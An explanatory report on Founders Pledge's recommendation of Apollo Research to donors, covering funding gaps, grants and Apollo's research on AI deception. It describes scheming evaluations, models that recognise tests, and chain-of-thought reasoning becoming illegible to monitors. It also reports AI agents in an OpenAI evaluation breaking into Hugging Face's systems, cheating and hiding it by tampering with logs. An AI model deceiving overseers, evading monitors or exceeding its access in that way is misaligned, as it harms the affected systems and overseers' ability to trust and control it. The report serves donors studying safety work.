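# Founders Pledge's recommendation of Apollo Research to donors, 2023–2024

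## What Founders Pledge recommended, and to whom

Founders Pledge is a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving their money away. Apollo Research is a London organisation, founded in 2023, that tests AI models for deception and studies their internal workings. Founders Pledge recommended that donors fund Apollo. This account is based on documents from Apollo and the funders, not the write-up behind the recommendation, so it does not establish who wrote the recommendation, when, or what Founders Pledge asked donors to give.

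Donors considering a gift because of the recommendation should first ask Founders Pledge for the text and check its date, since the same praise would rest on very different evidence in mid-2023 and in December 2024. In mid-2023, Apollo was a new group with a research agenda. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports that by December 2024 it had tested OpenAI's o1 model before the public could use it.

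### Apollo Research in 2023

In its launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to give effectively, Apollo Research described AI models that outwardly seem aligned (pursuing the goals their developers intended) but are in fact misaligned. Apollo thought such deception was a crucial step in many catastrophic scenarios, and that detecting it in real models was the most important and most tractable way to address it.

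This is usually called deceptive alignment. Suppose a company trains a model to handle its purchasing, and retrains it whenever it overspends. A deceptively aligned model would keep to the budget during training only because overspending leads to retraining, and would overspend once nobody was checking. In training, it would look the same as an honest model. Apollo later used the term "scheming" for when a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

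Apollo split its agenda between evaluations and interpretability. An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, a model might be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but refuse nearly every time someone asks for one. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. If a model gives a wrong answer, a researcher might look at the numbers passing through the network and find the right answer represented there, which they could not have learned from the output alone.

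Those numbers are hard to read, partly because of superposition, in which a network packs several unrelated concepts into the same units, so that no single unit has one clear meaning. According to the announcement on its website, Apollo Research was working on a new approach to that problem. The forum version also includes a plan to benchmark interpretability tools by checking whether a given tool can do a specific job.

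Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research. The organisation had no charitable status at the start, and Rethink Priorities, a research charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering money on its behalf. In its giving instructions, Apollo directed British donors to Rethink Priorities' entry on the platform Giving What We Can, where they could claim Gift Aid, and German donors with more than €20,000 to give to its partner Effektiv Spenden. A donor who followed Founders Pledge's advice would therefore, in practice, have paid another charity. The arrangement ended in January 2026, when Apollo Research (2026) announced its move to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose.

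### Advice and grants

Entrepreneurs join Founders Pledge by making a binding pledge to give part of their proceeds to charity. Its research team studies causes and organisations and tells members where it thinks their money would do the most good, so its advice can influence far more money than Founders Pledge itself holds. When it launched its AI report in June 2024, Founders Pledge said its members had pledged over $10 billion and donated more than $950 million.

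Founders Pledge runs pooled funds, to which anyone can contribute and from which its staff make grants. The relevant one is the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which covers war between great powers, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. It dates from 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry on Founders Pledge. Its managers generally review grants every quarter and pass on everything they receive, according to *Founders Pledge*, the fund's page on the donation site Every.org.

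When Founders Pledge recommends an organization, the donor decides whether to give and pays. A grant from the fund is a somewhat stronger sign of conviction, because Founders Pledge has committed money in its care and has had to turn down other uses for it. Its staff also do work that falls between the two, identifying, evaluating and advising on grants that outside philanthropists pay for. For 2023, Founders Pledge reported $5.51 million in such grants, about seventeen times the $322,170 it granted from the fund. A recommendation can therefore have a large effect without appearing in the fund's accounts.

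Founders Pledge's recommendation was advice to donors. The word causes confusion because Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, used it for an actual award, with an amount and a date. Its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) says that it "recommended a grant" to Apollo.

Apollo is not among the ten grantees that Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* lists for the fund that year, or the five in its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). For earlier years, the accounts only set a ceiling on what the fund could have given Apollo. The fund had granted $3,573,260 by the end of 2025, $1,676,315 of it that year, which leaves about $1.9 million for all earlier grants. Part of that went to Global Shield, an advocacy group on catastrophic risk that, as Founders Pledge reported, the fund and six members launched with $550,000.

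The fund was also small. By the end of 2024, donors had paid in roughly $2.7 million, less than twice Open Philanthropy's start-up grant to Apollo. If the recommendation brought Apollo a large sum, the money probably came from members or other donors rather than from the fund.

Members' gifts are harder to trace. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, a public database that goes back to 2016, omits some recipients for confidentiality and does not list every grant. A gift meant for Apollo might also be recorded under the name of Rethink Priorities. A member may well have given to Apollo in 2023 or 2024, but the public grant lists contain no evidence of it.

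### How Founders Pledge chooses

Founders Pledge calls its grantmaking "research-first". According to its *Requests for funding* page, staff typically find a promising intervention through their own research and then support organisations that can deliver it at scale. Founders Pledge also invites applications, but only from education and job-training programmes in low- and middle-income countries, preferably with annual budgets above $1 million and measurable impact. An AI research group therefore cannot apply and has to wait for the staff to find it.

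Founders Pledge describes its research team's picks as neglected and underfunded, often early-stage or little known, and says that they need more extensive due diligence for that reason. Apollo was early-stage in 2023, but whether it was underfunded depends on what other funders were giving. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, which sets out the present strategy, says the programme aims to fill gaps where the largest funders are too slow, too politically constrained or too closely tied to particular actors. By that standard Apollo looks like an awkward fit, since one of the largest funders in the field had backed it since about its first month.

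These principles are general, and two write-ups of other AI organisations show more clearly what a donor reads. Founders Pledge's *FAR AI* recommends a technical research group that works mainly in the United States. It describes the problem, then the group's activities, then the reasons for the recommendation and how the group would use new money. It argues that safety is neglected because it is a public good, so private firms invest too little in it. It also cites FAR AI's record of bringing Western and Chinese scientists together and influencing research at major AI companies, partly through red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses).

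Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* follows much the same plan for a group that tries to influence companies and governments. It adds a message in which the group says it is raising money for 2025 and thanks Founders Pledge for the endorsement.

Neither write-up contains a budget, a funding gap in dollars or an estimate of cost-effectiveness. There is also little comparison with other options. Founders Pledge writes that FAR AI "stands out for addressing a future-oriented, high-leverage issue", but this is equally true of Apollo and every other group working on catastrophic risk from AI. Founders Pledge may have a fuller private analysis, and its write-up on Apollo may be more detailed than these. But if that write-up follows the same pattern, a donor would have to find out independently how much money Apollo needed and who else was likely to provide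 it.

### The 2024 report on advanced AI

Founders Pledge set out its general case on AI in a 140-page technical report by its researcher Tom Barnes, who had spent part of 2024 on secondment to the UK government as an AI expert. *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes 2024) announced the report on the Effective Altruism Forum on 21 June. Barnes expects highly capable general AI within a couple of decades and possibly within a few years. He argues in the report that companies are racing to build it without enough caution and that governments are too poorly equipped to restrain them, which leaves a gap for philanthropists to fill.

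It picks out four areas for funding, and Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* names an organisation for each:

| Area | Recommended organisation |
|---|---|
| Global resilience | Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Government capacity | Institute for Law and AI |
| Coordination between major players | Effective Institutions Project |
| Technical safety research | FAR AI |

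Apollo is not listed there. It would naturally have fit under technical safety research, which already included FAR AI, another organization that works on model evaluation.

It is unclear whether Founders Pledge recommended Apollo before or after the four organisations in the announcement. The announcement says that Founders Pledge was evaluating more organisations and hoped to release more recommendations, which suggests that the Apollo recommendation came later. But the forum version calls the four "some of our latest" recommendations, so there may have been earlier ones that it did not repeat. The one organisation that Founders Pledge put forward for technical safety in June 2024 was not Apollo.

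The report's reasoning drew some sharp criticism on the forum. One commenter rejected the claim that companies have an incentive to behave recklessly because society bears the harm, arguing that an existential risk threatens the developers too. The commenter thought the real problem was that nobody can easily predict what wide deployment of AI will do. The commenter also disputed that humanity must get alignment right on the first try. In the commenter's view, early general systems will be too weak to disempower anyone, so developers will get many attempts and learn from each.

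These objections weaken the case for recommending Apollo less than they weaken the report as a whole. If ignorance is the main problem, testing models is a sensible response, and if there will be many attempts, somebody has to examine each one. The commenter's remaining objection, which is more fundamental, is that even an AI with its own goals might find trade and compromise more useful than harming people. In that case, a model with hidden goals would be less dangerous than the report assumes.

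### Where the fund's AI money goes now

Six of the ten grants the Founders Pledge fund made in 2025 went to diplomatic channels, mostly unofficial talks between experts from rival powers. The largest grant, $400,000, paid for research on how to end a nuclear war. Several grants concerned AI, including $250,000 for a dialogue on AI governance in Northeast Asia, but none paid for testing AI models.

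That changed in 2026. Sammy Martin, who joined in 2025 and now researches AI funding for the programme, described five grants worth over $1 million in the first half of the year. Three of them, $763,000 in all, support evaluation, which is Apollo's field:

- FAR.AI received $500,000 for tests of whether models manipulate people. An earlier test of its kind had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by over 50 percentage points.
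- Apart Research received $200,000 for similar tests on behalf of the EU AI Office, the regulator whose enforcement powers began in August.
- The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard that makes results comparable across models.

Members' contributions are rarely visible, but the Founders Pledge community supplied $100,000 of FAR.AI's grant and half of Apart's. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also received $100,000, so two of the four organisations from the 2024 report have since received grants from the fund. Founders Pledge does not explain why Apollo, by then a company with private investors, is not among the recipients. The grants show that Founders Pledge takes evaluation seriously enough to fund it, but they give little indication of whether it would still choose Apollo.

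### How much weight others give its judgement

Giving What We Can, which helps donors find effective charities, no longer recommends the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. Its entry for the fund, *Founders Pledge*, gives a procedural reason. Giving What We Can had included the fund because an impact-focused evaluator managed it, but it now limits its recommendations to those of evaluators it has examined and chosen to rely on. The entry does not make clear whether Giving What We Can examined Founders Pledge without choosing to rely on it or never examined it, and it contains no criticism of any grant. Donors can still give to the fund through the platform, but they cannot cite Giving What We Can as having checked Founders Pledge's work on catastrophic risks.

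In *Invest in a future where AI benefits everyone*, FAR.AI tells its donors that Founders Pledge and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) have endorsed it. This suggests that Founders Pledge's endorsement is useful for fundraising, though charities tend to display any praise they get.

Open Philanthropy's opinion counts for more, but Open Philanthropy is not disinterested. It has supported Founders Pledge for years, including $2.25 million in general support in 2023, and was also funding Apollo's start that year. Donors should therefore not count the two organisations' support for Apollo as two wholly separate judgements. In December 2024, Open Philanthropy (2024) published its staff's suggestions for individual donors, which include Founders Pledge as a place to support effective giving. Under risks from advanced AI, the list has three organisations, including the Centre for Long-Term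 Resilience, and a set of pooled funds, but no separate entry for Apollo.

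## Checking the case for Apollo's work

Anyone who recommended Apollo in mid-2023 was recommending a plan. In its launch post, Apollo Research set out a theory of change, an account of how its work should lead to less danger from AI. It had four routes:

- Research: Apollo improves interpretability and evaluations, and academics and AI companies use the results. The research has to succeed, but no company has to give Apollo access to its models.
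- Auditing: companies let Apollo examine their most advanced models, and Apollo helps them find out whether a model is deceptive before they release it. Apollo needs both the access and tests that work.
- Demonstrations: Apollo shows dangerous behaviour in controlled settings, and companies then come under pressure to prove their models safe, much as drug makers have to. The audience has to start demanding that proof.
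- Advice to governments: Apollo helps officials write guidelines and laws on testing. Governments have to adopt them.

Apollo did not think auditing alone would make advanced AI safe, because someone would still have to work out how to align it. Its best argument for auditing was that detection gives developers more than one attempt. A company that can spot a deceptive model can discard it, change the training and try again. Otherwise, it may discover the deception only after release. Most of the case therefore depends on detection, and it is much weaker if a capable model can hide its deception from the tests.

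Early donors could also read a comment by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger on *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Apollo's page on Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. Hubinger wrote that his ideal agenda for a new alignment organisation would be "pretty close" to Apollo's, and he was especially excited about combining deception tests with interpretability. He had mentored Hobbhahn, so he knew Hobbhahn's abilities well but was hardly neutral.

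### Auditing the most advanced models

In 2023, Apollo could only assume that AI companies would give it access, but within a year it had some. In its first-year review, Apollo Research (2024) reported that it had tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers retrain OpenAI's models on their own data, before the service launched. It had also advised an AI company on the deceptive alignment part of its safety policy. By December 2024, Apollo Research had tested o1, was also working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was starting work with Amazon and Microsoft. A donor at that point could reasonably conclude that companies would give Apollo access.

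The main result of that period was a paper, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, which came out alongside OpenAI's safety report on o1. Apollo found that several leading models could scheme "in context", meaning that they could covertly pursue a goal picked up from the instructions and documents in front of them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the common pattern for such tests. Researchers give a model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information. Then they add a conflicting instruction, a threat of shutdown or a chance to escape oversight, and watch what the model does.

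CSIS cautions that people easily misread such findings, because the alarming behaviour occurs under staged conditions and does not mean that today's AI products are plotting against anyone. The title of Apollo's paper claims that models are capable of scheming. Donors cannot infer from that, or from the headlines of December 2024, how often the same models would scheme in ordinary work.

The result still mattered because it removed an argument that companies might have relied on. Apollo had earlier described three ways to build a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use. A company could argue that the model cannot do the reasoning that scheming requires, that it could scheme but not do serious harm, or that safeguards would hold even if it schemed competently. After the paper, Apollo concluded that the first argument no longer worked in general. It advised developers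 to monitor the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

Apollo also changed its plans accordingly. It turned to testing whether a model could cause harm, such as by planting a hidden backdoor in another AI system or steering a safety researcher's work. From about the second quarter of 2025, it planned to test safeguards on the assumption that the model was already scheming. This is probably the best evidence for Apollo that a donor had by the end of 2024, because Apollo had tested a claim that mattered to developers, found that it failed, and moved on to the next claim.

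By 2026, evidence of AI deception had also appeared outside deception tests. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. By Painter's account, the agents had found ways to cheat on the evaluation and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

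That supports Apollo's choice of problem. It is less flattering to the kind of testing that Apollo did in 2024. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. It cites three limits of such tests:

- A company may use a model internally long before release, and a misaligned model could do damage there, for example by corrupting its successor.
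- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.
- Models may recognise that someone is testing them.

Apollo now wants "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with the same access as employees, and has tried this at OpenAI. Its November 2026 summary describes a pilot in which six evaluators spent four months looking at training, evaluations and internal use, and published reports.

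Critics have long worried that outside auditors depend on the companies they audit, and the pilot makes that worry more serious in one respect. Apollo sees far more than it did in 2024, but only with the permission of the company it is assessing, which also gives it work. Apollo published norms on conflicts of interest in November 2025 and is calling for publicly reported assessments. These steps should help, but they don't give Apollo a right of access. Any outside group that relies on a company's consent to examine unreleased models has the same problem, so this is a reason to read Apollo's reports on its partners carefully rather than to prefer another evaluator.

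### Overlap with METR

Donors in 2023 could fairly ask why the field needed Apollo when ARC Evals, since renamed METR, was already testing models for dangerous abilities. Apollo gave three differences. It would concentrate on deception, while ARC Evals covered many abilities, such as self-replication and acquiring resources. It would use interpretability and fine-tuning from the start, while ARC Evals mostly tested behaviour. It would also do basic research in interpretability. Apollo called its approach "narrow and deep" and added that a second, somewhat independent team would be worth having even if the two did the same thing.

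The argument from independence has held up better than the three differences between Apollo and METR. Two of the three relied on interpretability, which is missing from Apollo's current list of teams. Apollo still focuses on deception, but METR now works on it too, as its account of agents hiding their cheating shows. When both organisations appeared before the Senate in September 2026, they emphasised somewhat different things. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do. Hobbhahn spoke more about scheming and about where the technology was heading. A donor choosing between them today would have to compare particular projects, since the differences given in 2023 no longer separate them clearly.

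### Models that can fool the tests

In May 2023 Apollo expected that sufficiently capable models would fool every behavioural evaluation, meaning every test that looks only at what a model does. To its credit, it said this in a post asking for money. It proposed using "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings. It also promised that if its tools proved inadequate for auditing dangerous models, it would make that widely known and argue against developing such models.

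The problem affects any attempt to measure progress. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI studied whether training could make models scheme less. If covert behaviour becomes much rarer in tests after such training, the model may have lost the tendency, or it may have become better at recognising tests and behaving well during them. Readers of a before-and-after comparison therefore also need to know how often the model suspected a test, and whether that suspicion changed its behaviour.

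By September 2026, Apollo was describing the difficulty as already present. Hobbhahn wrote in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse while capabilities advance rapidly. One of his examples of this progress was a coding task on which Anthropic's Claude achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold one in April 2026.

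Monitoring a model's chain of thought, which Apollo had told developers to do in December 2024, is one of the tools at risk. At the hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far off AI systems were from communicating in a way people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He said researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had already seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand. Developers could train other models to translate it, but he called that "a very brittle solution" and said researchers had no reliable one yet.

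In 2023 Apollo forecast that behavioural tests would fail altogether against capable enough models. In 2026 it reported only that detection was getting less reliable, and researchers were still catching models misbehaving. The trend is in the direction Apollo expected, which has mixed implications for a donor. Apollo understood early what would go wrong with its own product, and it has partly kept its promise by telling a Senate subcommittee so. But the measures Hobbhahn recommended, according to Liu, were independent evaluation throughout development, stronger monitoring, and keeping models' reasoning open to inspection, which fall some way short of arguing against the development of particular models.

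Apollo has also lowered the priority of evaluations. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that evaluations of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. Evaluations now come second to what Apollo calls the "Science of Scheming", which is research on whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. Apollo plans to study how behaviour changes as models become more aware of their situation and as developers train them on longer tasks. If this works, it could warn developers about scheming before they build a model that is good at hiding it, but it would not show whether the model they already have is honest.

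### What became of interpretability

Interpretability was supposed to fill that gap. Apollo at first kept this work separate from behavioural testing because it thought interpretability methods were not yet good enough for the most advanced models, but it hoped to combine the two later. In an early hiring notice, Apollo argued that the combination would give stronger assurance than behavioural tests alone. Open Philanthropy named interpretability as a focus of its start-up grant to Apollo, and its record of a later grant, *Apollo Research — General Support*, still lists it.

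The first year produced three papers. One improved the training of sparse dictionaries, which break a network's internal activity into a large set of features, ideally with one meaning each. The other two presented a new theory and a method based on it, the Local Interaction Basis. The method gave mostly negative results. Apollo thought the theory might still be useful, but admitted that it had tried to scale up to large models before it was sure the method worked on toy ones.

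Apollo had also kept its interpretability work private for six months because it feared that publishing would help companies build more capable AI. The lack of outside feedback was a bigger drawback than Apollo had expected, and it was later unsure whether it had made the right decision. A donor reading this in May 2024 would have learned that Apollo reported its failures candidly and that its largest interpretability project had not succeeded.

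By December 2024 Apollo had a new method, Sparse Parameter Decomposition. Sparse dictionaries describe a network's activity as it processes an input, but they do not directly show how the network's parameters, the fixed numbers it learned in training, produce that activity. The new method splits the parameters into simple subnetworks and searches for the smallest set that accounts for what the network does. If a small network had learned both to add numbers and to sort words, a good decomposition would return one part for each skill, and only the adding part would matter when the input was a sum. Apollo had encouraging results, but only on toy models built to test the method, and it noted that challenges remained.

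A more practical project used probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether it is being deceptive. The project comes closest to the white-box test that Apollo promised in 2023. Its preliminary finding was that probes could serve as one of several layers of defence but were not reliable enough on their own. Apollo especially wanted to know whether they would still work in realistic settings where a model acts as an agent.

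At that time Apollo was looking for a large funder so that it could expand the team. It argued that most interpretability research followed the same directions as the AI companies, and that the field needed a strong group outside them. But in a 2025 job advertisement Apollo said it was not hiring for interpretability, and in a summary of the May 2026 update it described work on scheming, monitoring and governance, but no interpretability team.

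Apollo's monitoring work takes a different approach. Apollo sells Watcher, a product that tracks coding agents in real time and can apply guardrails. It also received a grant to build "black box" monitors for scheming, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A black-box monitor assesses an agent by what it does and writes, without access to its internal activity. Such monitors are easier to use across many companies' models, but a model that can fool a behavioural test might also fool them.

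Donors who gave in 2023 or 2024 because of the interpretability work helped pay for published papers that other researchers can build on, a promising method at the toy stage, and some useful negative results. They did not help establish a lasting team. Apollo was free to move unrestricted gifts to whatever work it judged best, and given the results, it may have judged well. Donors who restricted their gifts to interpretability have a stronger claim to an explanation, and should ask Apollo how it spent the money and where the unfinished research went. Anyone who wants to fund interpretability now should look elsewhere.

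The change also affects donors who don't value interpretability for its own sake, because Apollo's 2023 case for auditing relied on it to catch models that fool behavioural tests. Embedded access, monitoring and research on how scheming arises may serve the same purpose, but Apollo has had much less time to show that they do.

### Demonstrations, and whether they are safe

Apollo's demonstrations drew a lot of attention for an organisation about six months old. For the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it showed that language models under pressure can strategically deceive the people they work for. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio referred to the result in a statement for a US Senate forum, and Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, referred to it in a speech. The BBC and Bloomberg covered it.

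It is harder to establish whether attention shifted the burden of proof onto companies. The main example at the Senate hearing nearly three years later was the Hugging Face break-in. Senator Josh Hawley used the growing number of such incidents to argue that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Apollo's early demonstrations may have helped prepare lawmakers to understand the incident, but a real attack would probably have got their attention anyway.

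Some people also objected in 2023 that this research is itself dangerous, because Apollo might accidentally create a deceptive model or publish instructions for making one. Apollo called the concern plausible but replied that the models of the time were too weak to cause the serious harms it worried about, so the information was worth the risk. It said it would keep reviewing that judgement. It also planned to test the components of deception separately: whether a model has goals, whether it can work out how to pursue them, and whether it understands its own situation. Apollo compared this to pointing out that someone has enough uranium for a bomb without building the bomb. It kept the option of testing for deception directly.

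The first part of that reply is less convincing now that models are far more capable. The Hugging Face break-in also began during an evaluation, run by OpenAI rather than Apollo, which shows that tests of dangerous abilities can do harm outside the laboratory. Apollo's most ambitious experiment of this type tried to show from start to finish how ordinary training for good outcomes could make a model deceptively aligned. Apollo drastically scaled it back because the project was too large, not because it was too risky. A donor could usefully ask what would make Apollo cancel an experiment on safety grounds.

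### Advice to governments

Apollo began advising governments early, publishing recommendations in *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) a month before the summit. In a submission to the US standards agency NIST, it presented itself as a specialist in AI that evades human control through deception. It also met officials from the EU AI Office, Singapore's media regulator and the UN's advisory body on AI, according to its *Our Current Policy Positions*.

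Apollo's work for the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is the strongest evidence on this list. The institute has its own technical staff and still paid Apollo to help build evaluations for deceptive abilities. Meetings and submissions are much weaker evidence, because officials hear from many groups.

Apollo also took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. It was one of many participants, and taking part does not show that it changed the text. Donors who value this work should ask Apollo which passage changed because of its input.

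The Senate hearing gave Apollo its most prominent platform. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "warning shots" and said AI companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. METR was there too, so senators would have heard from an independent evaluator even without Apollo, though perhaps not as much about scheming or unreadable reasoning. The senators disagreed about what to do. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that the United States would lose ground if it slowed down and China did not, while Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls its internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

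## Checking the funding need and the other funders

In its 2023 launch post, Apollo Research estimated its first-year funding gap at $1.4 million. It also thought it could effectively use another $4–6 million in total, and raised that estimate to $7–10 million on 4 June, within a week of launching.

A funding gap is the money an organisation still needs to carry out its current plan. Room for more funding is the further money it could use well, including for growth. Apollo's gap depended on its budget and the money it already had, while its room for more funding also depended on how many good researchers it could find and how quickly it could put them to work. When Apollo revised its hiring plans, its room for more funding rose by $3–4 million and the gap stayed at $1.4 million. Donations that helped close the gap paid for work Apollo had already planned, while any beyond that paid for expansion,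 which may also have been worthwhile but needs a separate argument.

The announcement on Apollo Research's website still gives the original estimate of $4–6 million. Donors who obtain the Founders Pledge text should therefore check which estimate it uses and whether it presents that estimate as a funding gap.

Apollo raised its estimates in its Manifund application that summer, when it thought it could productively spend $5–7 million in its first year and $10–20 million in its second. Nobody can really test those numbers, because traceable grants for 2023 and 2024 total only about $4.8 million. Apollo tested o1 and published its scheming paper with roughly that amount, plus some commercial income. It evidently did not need the larger sums for the work it became known for, though it might have done more with them.

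### The grants

Apollo at first declined to list its funders publicly. Austin Chen of Manifund asked it to disclose at least the total. After checking with its two largest funders, Apollo gave their amounts: about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports work on the long-term survival of humanity. A few others had given less than $200,000 in total. The SFF money came as "speculation grants", advances that the fund makes before a funding round closes, so its final contribution for 2023 may have been higher.

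| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | June 2023 | $1,535,480 | Startup costs |
| SFF, speculation grants | 2023 | About $500,000 | Not specified |
| Manifund | From July 2023 | $339,409 | Hiring for interpretability and evaluations |
| Open Philanthropy | May 2024 | $2,178,700 | General support |
| SFF, 2024 round | 2024 | About $251,000 | Not specified |
| AI Safety Fund | 2025 | Part of a pool of over $5 million | Monitors for scheming |

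Manifund's ledger confirms its total, showing that Apollo withdrew $310,249 in 2023, followed by smaller sums of $15,160, $4,000 and $10,000. Nearly all of the first withdrawal came from two regrantors, people who choose which projects to fund with a budget from Manifund. Evan Hubinger gave $100,000 and Tristan Hume gave $200,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 award is the least certain entry, and donors should check it against the fund's list of recommendations before relying on it.

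Apollo depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, whose two grants total $3,714,180. That is about 77% of the traced money if the SFF's 2023 advances are included, and about 86% without them. The 77% figure is better, although it still omits the small funders, the AI Safety Fund and commercial income.

By May 2024, Apollo Research counted seven philanthropic sources of funding. Three were Open Philanthropy, the SFF and Manifund, and members of Founders Pledge could be among the other four. If they gave before the Manifund application, they gave less than $200,000 in total, because all the smaller funders together had given less than that by then.

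### What a researcher cost

On Manifund, Apollo asked for about $600,000 to hire three researchers or engineers for a year, at $200,000 each. Manifund's first $310,249 would have paid for about one and a half of these positions.

Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor who strongly supported the application, thought Apollo looked expensive per person compared with the other projects on Manifund. Apollo replied that its figure included computing, pensions, insurance, travel, visas and an office, which independent researchers usually leave out of their applications. It also said that many technical jobs at AI safety organisations around San Francisco started above $200,000 in salary alone, and that a software engineer at Anthropic in London earned £250,000–420,000 before equity. Apollo put its own salaries at between a half and a tenth of what the big AI companies paid.

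This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Apollo was extravagant, but a weaker one to a donor choosing between one Apollo researcher and two or three independent ones. Anthropic's salaries matter to that donor only if Apollo's staff would otherwise work there or somewhere similar. Abramovitch thought several of them could. He preferred funding researchers inside Apollo to funding them independently, and expected Apollo to outperform most grants per dollar within two years. Hume added that the work needed little computing power and that a London office could hire people who would struggle to get an American visa.

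Apollo also wanted to raise its salaries. If it did, later donations would fund fewer new researchers per dollar, and part of each gift would go to keeping existing staff. The raises may still be worth funding. In its first-year review, Apollo reported that some talented people had taken industry jobs because Apollo could not match the pay or make firm offers quickly enough.

Hubinger and another commenter, Anton Makiievskyi, worried more about growth. Apollo answered that it had plenty of experiments to run and experienced supervisors to manage new staff, and that it could skip a hiring round. Hiring late would be harder to fix, since a round took about three months. Apollo then grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, the low end of its forecast of 15 to 30 by June 2024.

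### What one more donation changed

A donation's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. For a donation to Apollo in mid-2023, that depends partly on whether the $1.4 million gap was what remained after Open Philanthropy's first grant. Apollo wrote at launch that it had "sufficient starter funding", but did not name the source.

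If the starter funding included Open Philanthropy's $1,535,480, Manifund's $310,249 reduced the gap from $1.4 million to about $1.09 million, and the next donor was still helping to pay for the first-year plan. If it did not, the two grants together came to $1,845,729, about $446,000 more than the gap, and the next donor was paying for growth. The SFF's $500,000 raises the surplus in the second case to about $946,000. In the first case, it cuts the remaining gap to about $590,000 if Apollo had not counted it as starter funding.

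The documents do not settle whether Open Philanthropy's first grant was part of Apollo's starter funding or came on top of it. The grant was for "startup costs", which sounds a lot like starter funding, and Apollo may have known the money was coming before the official award date. But Apollo wrote at launch that it would start hiring once it had closed its funding gap, which suggests that the $1.4 million was for the people it already had. At $200,000 each, its eight founding members would have cost about $1.6 million a year. Open Philanthropy's money would have almost covered that, so it is hard to see why Apollo would still have needed another $1.4 million before hiring anyone. It is therefore somewhat more likely that the grant came on top of the starter funding and closed the gap, though Apollo may have included some new staff in its first-year budget.

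The Manifund donors' money more clearly paid for growth, whatever the funding gap had originally included. By the time they gave, Apollo had enough money to keep its current team for about a year, and it was asking for three more salaries.

A donor also has to consider whether somebody else would have paid for that growth. A hypothetical gift of $200,000 in July 2023 would have paid for one researcher for a year. If nobody else would have paid, the gift added a year of research. If Apollo would have made the same hire with Open Philanthropy's next grant in May 2024, the gift brought the hire forward by about ten months. If another funder was about to give the same amount, the gift mainly left that funder with $200,000 for something else, and its value depends on how the funder used it.

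Chen expected other funders to be generous because so many people praised Apollo. But several funders had assumed that somebody else had already covered the whole gap, or had offered less because they expected others to offer more. If every donor reasons that way, a popular organisation can end up short of money. The existence of larger funders therefore does not by itself make a gift worthless, but a donor could have asked Apollo which hire would not happen without the money.

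### Adding to a large funder's grantee

Abramovitch could not understand why Open Philanthropy and the SFF did not fund Apollo in full. He guessed that they feared starting another company that would speed up AI, or wanted to save their money and let others give. On the first guess, Apollo replied that it trained no models and would find it hard to become such a company.

Large funders sometimes choose not to cover a group's whole budget. In Open Philanthropy's (2024) staff suggestions for individual donors, published that December, Melanie Basnak explained that her programme did not fully fund the effective-giving groups it supported, so that they would find other donors. Open Philanthropy has not said that it took the same approach to Apollo. If it did, small gifts would have added to Apollo's income rather than replacing part of a grant. They would also have made Apollo less vulnerable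 to a change of mind at one foundation. That matters for an evaluator, which may need to publish findings that its supporters dislike.

Open Philanthropy knew far more than a small donor about how much money Apollo could use, and it could reduce its next grant if others gave more. Abramovitch was also concerned that nobody was deciding how much Apollo should receive. Apollo wanted to raise as much as it could, but he doubted that this was best for the field, partly because of the time Apollo spent on fundraising.

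On AI risk, the staff suggested:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that takes no money from industry. Gifts to it are not tax-deductible.
- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for which Open Philanthropy was matching donations one for one.
- The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government. The staff thought it was among the grantees that would benefit most from more varied funding.
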